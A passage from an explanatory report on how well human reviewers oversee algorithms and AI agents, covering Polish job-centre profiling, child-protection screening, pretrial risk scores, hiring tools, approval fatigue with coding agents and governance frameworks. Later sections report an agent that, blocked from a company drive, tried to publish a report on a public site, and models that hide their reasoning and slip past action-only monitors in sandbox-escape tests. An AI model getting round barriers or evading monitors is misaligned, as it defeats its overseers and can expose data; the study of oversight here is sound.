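From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The software added up points for the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III, about a third of the unemployed in the early years, could get very little, and nobody could appeal against their profile.

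Human intervention fell to the counsellor, who saw the proposed profile and could change it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites a ministry count in which counsellors had changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. In other figures the rate was higher, but still below 4%. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and at a rate of 0.58% would have changed the profiles of one or two of them.

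Disagreeing with the software took more work than agreeing with it. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day.

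Training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. The ministry worried that people would lie to get more help, so it presented overrides partly as a way to catch them. Counsellors had less guidance for cases where they thought the formula had misjudged an honest person. The EDPS adds that counsellors had too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

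The override rate of 0.58% shouldn't be read as approval, and automation bias doesn't explain it very well. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, described in Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Some of this discontent was about the short list of help allowed for each profile, rather than about the software putting people in the wrong profile.

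In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the reviewer's circumstances, which she groups into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In Poland, these circumstances varied between offices, so a national override rate averages together different practices. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the computer in effect made the final decision in many areas. Elsewhere, staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, or adjusted it to suit what the job seeker wanted.

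The rate also leaves out what counsellors did before the software produced a profile. They decided how to explain a question, whether to ask it at all, and which answer to tick. One question was why the person found it difficult to take up work, and homelessness wasn't among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Choices like these could change the score without appearing as an override, so counsellors had considerable but hidden influence over the results. Job seekers couldn't see or correct what the counsellor had entered.

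It is hard to say whether the recorded overrides improved decisions, because it isn't clear what a correct profile would have been. The ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. Someone near a boundary could therefore get a different profile because the ministry had moved it.

Poland's profiling system ended in June 2019 for reasons that had little to do with overrides. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that the government had set out the data used for profiling in the wrong kind of legal act. The state audit office had also found that people at most of the job centres it inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. Counsellors heard these misunderstandings every day but could only change profiles individually.

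### Child protection calls in Allegheny County

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at noticing when the software was wrong. They take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which ones need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores families from 1 to 20 using welfare, health and criminal justice records. If the model's score for the risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

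The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong data. Database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so some families got the wrong score, though most scores were right or nearly right. No researcher could ethically have caused such a fault on purpose, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the accident to study how staff responded to wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to December 2017.

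The tool influenced staff. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for a mandatory investigation, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they still did not investigate 34% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, even though each override required a supervisor's approval. When the label was there only because of the fault, they overrode it 43% of the time.

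That is a fairly modest difference. Staff overrode false labels about a quarter more often than labels in general, and still investigated 57% of the families with a false label. They did better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. When a family should have had a mandatory label, staff were about as likely to investigate whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

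These staff were therefore good at finding cases the software had missed, which the readers in the 2026 mammography study did badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several explanations. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's history in a separate system that still held the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Because they saw only a score and not the factors behind it, they may have had more reason to check the original records. Nobody could test these explanations, because the fault affected everyone at once. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well.

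Staff caught errors here in the sense that they made better decisions about individual families, but they apparently didn't discover the fault itself.

 

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the error if the screen had shown the data behind each score. A worker who sees a surprisingly low score can investigate the family and move on, while the software keeps giving wrong scores to other families.

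The records only partly show whether the better-looking decisions were better. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low got services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests staff had picked out families who needed help. But nobody visited the families whose calls staff had turned away, so the county can't know how many of them needed help.

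### Judges who depart from a risk score

The same difficulty is more serious in courts. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. In many courts, an algorithm first estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. These outcomes can be observed only for defendants who are released, so nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come back to court.

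Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 people, a judge releases 54 of them anyway, and 16 of the 54 miss court. If 30% of the 100 would have missed court if released, the judge did no better than choosing at random, because 30% of 54 is about 16. If 50% would have missed court, the judge was very good at identifying the reliable ones. The court records would be the same in both cases, and we can't know the percentage for all 100 because the judge detained the other 46.

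Researchers can address this by comparing judges who handle similar cases but differ in how many people they release. If a lenient judge releases 95 out of 100 people, researchers can see the outcomes for nearly all of them, which helps them estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods for measuring the accuracy of overrides when some outcomes are missing. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

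*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The judges also had information that the algorithm didn't use, including details of the charges and the defendant's mental health, but for most of them this didn't lead to better overrides.

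Judges varied widely around this average. The other 10% of judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A court that took away every judge's discretion would lose the good overrides along with the bad ones. It might do better to learn what the successful judges did, though it would need many cases from each judge to tell skill from luck.

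The contrast with Allegheny County is probably due partly to the kind of error. Hotline staff there were compensating for faulty data and had the correct data in another system, whereas the judges were trying to predict better than an algorithm that was working as intended.

Judges also respond to things other than the defendant's risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they went back to normal. They overrode fewer of these recommendations because they wanted to keep their jobs, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

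Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a related effect in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges getting less of the blame for a release that goes badly if the algorithm recommended it. This is close to the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since blame shifts from the human to the software.

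### Randomised trials of a pretrial score

A randomised trial avoids part of the problem of missing outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2024) reports on a Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial risk score. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the score and its recommendation. The judge still decided in every case whether to require cash bail.

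Random assignment makes it possible to compare decisions made with and without the score, without knowing what any particular detained person would have done if released. In a hypothetical example, judges see the score in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000, and release 700 people in each group. Of those released, 140 miss court in the group without the score and 120 in the group with it. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released. The judges with the score must therefore have detained about 20 more of those people and released about 20 more who would turn up.

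In the real trial, the recommendations didn't make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone were less accurate than the judge's, and so were those made by a large language model. It is harder to measure the accuracy of an algorithm acting alone, because it would have released some people whom the judge held, and we don't know how they would have behaved if released.

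This result may not contradict the finding that an algorithm beat 90% of judges, because the studies covered different courts, tools and decisions. Imai looked at all bail decisions, while Angelova and colleagues concentrated on overrides. Neither study supports a general rule that judges improve on algorithms, or the reverse, which is a good reason to test a tool in the court that plans to use it.

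*Triage Score* (2026), which uses data from a newer randomised trial in Utah, points out that "release" refers to the judge's decision, not necessarily to what happens to the defendant. Someone the judge releases may stay in custody because the arrest broke the terms of an earlier release, immigration officers want to deport them, or they need a psychiatric evaluation. People still in custody have little opportunity to commit new crimes outside, so counting them as successful releases would make the judge's decisions look better than they were.

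In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes from the wider literature that AI tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly decide as they would anyway, a risk score can't do much harm or good, and a court can't assume that a more accurate score will produce more accurate decisions.

### Hiring in the UK

Employers can review some applicants carefully and others hardly at all within the same process. The ICO's 2026 report on recruitment drew on evidence from more than 30 employers. Many used tools that give each applicant a "fit" score, based on evidence such as written answers and skills tests. A hiring manager then looks at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chooses who goes to the next stage.

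Most of the employers regarded this as decision support because a manager made the selection. The ICO disagrees in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, citing frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers also couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

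In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can also read the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager therefore makes the decision about green candidates but only confirms the software's decision to reject red ones, so the ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

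A manager who reads only the highest-scoring applicants' answers may have a practical reason. An employer with three vacancies needs three good people, and starting with the highest scores is the quickest way to find them. Missing a fourth good person further down the list does the employer very little harm. That person may miss out on a job, but isn't there to complain and probably doesn't know that nobody read their answers.

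An overall override rate can hide how unevenly a manager reviews applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. The manager reads every green application and turns down 40, then reads 50 amber ones and puts 10 through. The manager rejects the other 850 applicants without reading their applications. If the tool's default is to accept green candidates and reject the others, the manager has overridden it 50 times, or in 5% of cases.

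| Tool's rating | Applicants | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Amber | 300 | 10 | 3.3% |
| Red | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A 5% rate looks like reasonable evidence that the manager is paying attention, but only to the green applications. If the tool has wrongly marked 30 good candidates red, the manager has found none of them. The employer won't discover these mistakes later either, because it never sees how rejected candidates would have done in the job.

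In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO, which cites the survey, accepts that employers may do this if they provide the safeguards the law requires.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate combines the reviewer's corrections with the reviewer's mistakes. In the notation used earlier, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides and f is the share of right ones:

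override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

Very different situations can produce the same number. The table gives three invented examples, each with 10,000 cases and 100 overrides.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive reviewer | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 920 |
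| Poor system, reviewer guessing | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1,080 |

All three organisations would report an override rate of 1%. Human review works very well in the first. The reviewer in the second is usually right to object but rarely does, and the third would be slightly better off with no reviewer.

A low override rate does limit how many errors reviewers can have corrected, because they can't correct an output without changing it. If the Polish software had put 5% of people in the wrong profile, counsellors who changed 0.58% of profiles could have corrected at most about 12% of the mistakes. An organisation that knows roughly how often its system is wrong can do the same calculation, and may find that its reviewers can't be correcting enough errors to be the safeguard it describes.

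A high override rate isn't reassuring either. The judges who rejected 54% of detention recommendations were not rubber-stamping them, but most of their overrides were no better than chance.

### Records that would tell the difference

An organisation has to check some of the outputs that a reviewer accepted to tell whether the system is good or the reviewer is inattentive. Suppose Dana's lender has 10,000 reviewed decisions and 100 overrides. It gives a random sample of 300 accepted outputs to an experienced loan officer who has plenty of time and can't see what the system or the reviewer decided. The officer finds that 15 (5%) are wrong, so the true error rate among accepted outputs is probably between about 3% and 8%. The officer also checks all 100 overrides and finds that 70 were right and 30 wrong.

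If 5% of the 9,900 accepted outputs are wrong, the reviewer missed 495 errors. Including the 70 that the reviewer corrected, the system made 565 errors in total. The reviewer therefore caught about 12% of the system's errors and overturned about 0.3% of its correct outputs. Review reduced the number of wrong decisions from 565 to 525. The lender can decide whether 40 fewer errors are worth the reviewer's salary, or whether to spend the money on a better model.

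This depends on the second loan officer being right, and that officer may miss the same things as the reviewer, such as the career-break problem. It also depends on there being a right answer, and there may not have been one for the Polish profiles.

Records of what reviewers opened, and for how long, are easier to collect. They are most useful when the organisation separates them by the system's recommendation. In the ICO's example, they would show that reviewers spent several minutes on each green candidate and a few seconds on each red one. Spending three seconds on a file is good evidence that nobody thought about it, though spending a long time doesn't prove that anyone did.

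Organisations should also compare reviewers. If a lender assigns files at random, and one clerk overrides 8% of outputs while another overrides 0.2%, the difference comes from the clerks. The lender can then check whose overrides turn out better. It should also record changes to the inputs, since Polish counsellors could influence a profile without overriding it.

Written reasons help an auditor understand an override, but in Poland having to write them was part of what discouraged counsellors from overriding the software. An organisation could also ask for a short reason for a random selection of acceptances, so that agreeing with the software isn't always less work.

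Finally, some outcomes will stay unknown unless the organisation sets out to find them. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and see how many repay. An employer could interview a few red candidates chosen at random. The interviews would take time, and the lender would lose money on some of the loans. A court can't release dangerous people at random, but it can randomise which cases come with a score, as the Wisconsin trial did.

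## How people supervise AI agents in practice

The counsellors, judges and hiring managers described so far mostly checked one output per person, whereas an AI agent produces a long series of outputs, many of them actions that change something. Agents have no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes them as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, to reach a goal the user has set. Developers usually build an agent around a language model and connect it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card.

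IMDA distinguishes what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can choose the way it reaches a goal. An agent with a lot of autonomy but no payment card might choose the wrong things to buy, but it can't spend any money.

### A purchase from start to finish

In this invented example, Dana is building a staircase and asks an AI agent to buy 14 solid oak treads, cut to 900 mm, for no more than £900. In about 40 steps, the agent searches websites, emails two suppliers, compares prices, fills in an order form, pays, and files the invoice. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are unrelated, the agent completes all 40 without a mistake only about 67% of the time. Many mistakes won't matter, but suppose that at step 12 the agent picks pine treads with a thin oak veneer, for £420. It can then carry out the other 28 steps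 correctly and still buy the wrong product.

Dana can set limits before the agent starts. She could give it a prepaid card with £900 on it, and let it draft emails but not send them. These limits work even when she isn't watching. The card would also cap her losses if a web page contained hidden instructions for the agent to send money elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. But the limits wouldn't stop the agent from spending £420 on veneer, because that is less than the amount on the card.

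She could also ask to approve the agent's plan. This would catch a misunderstanding about the job, but here the plan correctly says "solid oak", because the agent hasn't made its mistake yet.

If the agent asks permission for every step, Dana gets 40 requests, most of them as trivial as "open this page?" The important one is whether to add a product code to the basket, and by then she may be clicking without reading. If the agent asks only before paying, she gets one request and can give it her full attention. As a joiner, she would spot the word "veneer" at once, but only if the request includes it, which "Pay £420 to the supplier?" does not.

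Dana could also watch the agent work and interrupt it, but if she has to watch for 20 minutes, she might as well order the treads herself. Until the agent pays, she can easily undo its work by emptying the basket or deleting a draft. Once the supplier has cut the wood to size, she probably can't get her money back. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stop buttons and rollbacks may not work for agents whose actions are irreversible. Approval is therefore most useful just before the agent does something Dana can't undo.

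Dana has one advantage over the clerk who reviewed her loan application, because she bears the consequences of any mistake she misses. But not every user does. If a lender's employee lets an agent write to customers, a bad letter mostly harms the customers.

### How often people approve, and how often they look

Most of the usage data comes from programming, where people adopted agents early. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

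People let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

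That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for part of it. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reproduced by The Greek Courier), so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. An interruption shows that somebody was looking at that moment, but not how much else they missed.

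In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave more detailed figures. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Like any override rate, this is hard to interpret alone, and Anthropic accepts that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they were evidently willing to disagree when they had something substantial to read.

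Many users had also set the agent to act without asking for approval. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved certain commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

Anthropic then ran an experiment that avoids the problem with approval rates, because the researchers knew which request was bad. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

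Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second piece of software checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Human review added almost nothing, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

These testers probably did worse than people would on their own projects, since none of their own data was at risk. The drop over a session looks like fatigue, but if Anthropic didn't choose the moment of the switch at random, the people who reached 50 requests might just have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a checker that blocks too much soon becomes a nuisance. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells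 the product and reports that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain entirely.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

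Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. If the checker blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

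### Whether people have moved from approving to monitoring

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The researchers found four kinds of oversight: developers set limits in advance, worked out a plan with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result.

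The developers rarely watched the agent work, and most looked at its reasoning only if something prompted them to. A few noticed trouble mainly because a run was taking unusually long. Correcting the agent midway often failed, and one participant had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers concentrated their effort before the agent started work and after it finished. Beforehand, they and the agent split the work into small pieces, partly so that there would be less to check later. How closely they reviewed the result depended on its use. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai makes a similar distinction. He runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he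 needs to, but reviews each item himself if it affects another team.

Fewer approvals mean less human oversight of individual actions, and there is little evidence that close monitoring has replaced it. People seem to have moved their attention to plans and finished work, which fits the 39% rejection rate for plans. This change may be sensible, because a person with one plan to read can think about it, and the approvals people gave up caught few problems.

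Reviewing an agent's plan and then its finished work has weaknesses. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers assumed the agent had followed its plan, and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Finished work is also harder to check when someone else wrote it, and developers who asked for one correction felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. These developers were experienced and worked mostly on short tasks in 2025, whereas someone who leaves an agent running overnight has far more to review.

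### The argument that agents wear down their supervisors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer".

Somebody has to supervise an agent while it runs. Testing before release can't cover everything, because nobody lists the agent's steps in advance, and checking the final output comes too late if the agent has already done harm, such as deleting a file. The supervisor is usually also the user, who is trying to get a job done and faces more plans, tool calls and explanations than anyone could read. They get tired and begin to approve by habit. Over months, their skills also fade from lack of use, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators, and people who learn a trade with agents may never acquire those skills.

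Mitchell and colleagues point out a problem that didn't arise in the plants Bainbridge described. Companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate their models, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write plans like that, making the next round of review even worse. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. A company that counted those approvals as successes would be rewarding the agent for proposing it.

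The evidence for these steps is uneven. It is good for fatigue within a session, and Anthropic's experiment, published about the same time, adds to it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is more indirect. Much of it comes from older automation, chatbots, or users' own accounts of feeling bored and detached. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is not much like supervising an agent, and less connectivity needn't mean worse judgement. For developers' growing distance from their code, they rely on the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote and which didn't follow anyone over time. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility.

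A better test would assign some people to work with agents for six months and others to work without them, then plant errors and compare how many each group catches. Until someone does this, the argument's short-term claim is much better supported than its long-term claim.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people's habits to keep up. This is only partly convincing, because the developers who stopped watching and started planning had adapted, though perhaps not well enough. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and they run out of both. They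 reject the idea that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because the training relies on the judgement of the same tired people.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction.** The agent pauses at important moments and asks the user something, such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Choosing what to ask about.** Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the agent presents related actions together for review.
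- **Monitoring the supervisor.** The employer tracks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and plants errors to see who notices.
- **Training.** People regularly do the job without AI, and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
- **Scheduling.** Supervisors take enforced breaks and hand long tasks over in shifts.
- **Job design.** The supervisor has the right expertise, has no output target, and doesn't benefit from approving.

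Monitoring the supervisor is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and an employer could easily use the data to rate staff. The last group is hard to apply to most people who use agents. Dana supervises her purchase because she wants the treads, and she won't hire a second joiner to approve them.

Choosing which actions need human approval looks the most promising, because it concentrates review on the riskiest ones. Auto mode is a version of this approach. But the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the software missed, so sending the remaining commands to a tired person wouldn't achieve much unless friction, breaks and better information first made that person better at reviewing them.

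### What governments and companies ask for

Singapore launched a framework for governing AI agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), sets out the framework's four parts: organisations should limit what agents can do, make people accountable for them, use technical controls, and help users to use agents responsibly. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

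IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It describes four levels of human involvement. A person might approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, give approval only at critical steps or when something fails, or just observe. Dana would be at the third level if she approved only the payment.

Whatever the level, IMDA recommends requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including making payments, deleting data and sending messages, and when an agent does something unusual. Users may add their own rules, such as a spending limit. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If the supervisor can't be reached, the default should be to refuse. An agent should never have wider permissions than the person who authorised it.

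This is close to what the purchasing example suggests, and more specific than most guidance for other kinds of AI. IMDA also tells organisations to audit their supervisors by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. As with other override rates, organisations can't tell from these figures alone whether supervisors are rubber-stamping the agent's decisions or the agent is performing well. To find out, they would need to plant errors or add a second check.

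One of IMDA's case studies shows how approval requirements can weaken in practice. Tencent's coding agent needs no permission to read files, and asks again in each session before editing them. But once a user approves a shell command, which can do far more damage than an edit, the approval can be permanent for that project or command. The agent does ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Without such a check, permanent approvals would accumulate much like the broad rules that Claude Code's users wrote.

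The ICO is at an earlier stage. It ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The call is not binding but will inform the statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO already has a firm position on responsibility. Its official Richard Nevinson said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

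Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence from the ICO under six themes. Eight concern transparency, more than any other theme. The ICO asks how companies produce summaries and audit trails showing what an agent did and with whose data, and how they keep logs that nobody can alter without detection. It also asks how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages.

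That last question matters for the UK's test of meaningful human involvement, because an agent may make a dozen small decisions before a person sees anything. Suppose Dana's lender had an agent collect her documents, summarise them and recommend a refusal. A careful reviewer could read the whole summary and not know that the agent had left out her landlord's letter. The reviewer or an auditor could find the omission in a log if they had time to check it.

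In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing tasks, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires a model to accept being shut down, and to let a task fail if it can only finish by getting round a rule.

Agents do sometimes try to work around barriers. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude couldn't upload a report to a company drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it. Under Microsoft's rule, the model should have given up or asked. But that rule is part of a draft code that Microsoft had not yet used in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it, so an organisation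 would still want software that blocks attempts like Claude's.

### Reasoning that people can't see

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. People and monitoring software can check this reasoning for signs that an agent has misunderstood the task or is planning something it shouldn't. This has been one of the more promising ways to supervise agents because it can reveal a problem before the agent acts.

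Supervising AI models by reading their reasoning is becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, published the month before, linked the ability to reason without writing it down with improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. If that is right, the problem is likely to grow as models get better.

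Written reasoning was never a full account of why an agent acted as it did. IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain an agent's actions, and one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that the agent's explanations were wrong about 10% of the time. Now there may be no written reasoning to read. This makes little difference to Dana, because she would check the product, the price and the supplier. It matters more to organisations that run thousands of agents and rely on software to read the reasoning.

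Supervisors can watch what agents do instead, but this has limits too. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The models were following instructions, so this doesn't show that they would try it unprompted. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Rules that require a system to be transparent to its supervisor, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, which asks that people can interpret the system's output, therefore can't be based on the assumption that a readable explanation is true. Limiting agents' access and requiring approval before irreversible actions don't depend on explanations, which is a good reason to put these measures in place first.

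### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders at several AI companies argued publicly over how far this delegation should go. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

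Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from one that governs society. Axios stood by its report.

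Delegation is easy to justify for some tasks. If software catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, insisting on the human check leaves users less safe. The case is harder to make for larger decisions, even though someone could argue that people are owed the best available judgement there too, whoever or whatever provides it. Nearly everyone agrees on which commands are dangerous, but people disagree about how much risk a lender should take on parents returning to work, and greater accuracy doesn't settle that. Those who want people in charge can also argue that voters can remove a bad government, while a society that has handed its decisions to AI may find it hard to take them back.

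Amodei's distinction between tasks and government resolves part of this, but the same work can be both. Scoring one loan application is a task. If every lender uses the same model, the way it treats career breaks affects parents much as a law would, even though nobody voted for it.

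## Official inquiries into failed oversight

Investigators can demand internal documents and question the people involved, so they can sometimes find out what a reviewer knew and what the reviewer's boss wanted, which override logs don't show. They have documented four failures of oversight in particular detail. In three, governments wrongly accused people of owing money or committing fraud. The fourth was a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car.

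### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person couldn't explain why, the department demanded repayment, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

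Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, loses her job, and correctly reports no earnings for the 13 fortnights she then spends on benefits. Averaged over the year, her pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the department would conclude that she had hidden A$13,000.

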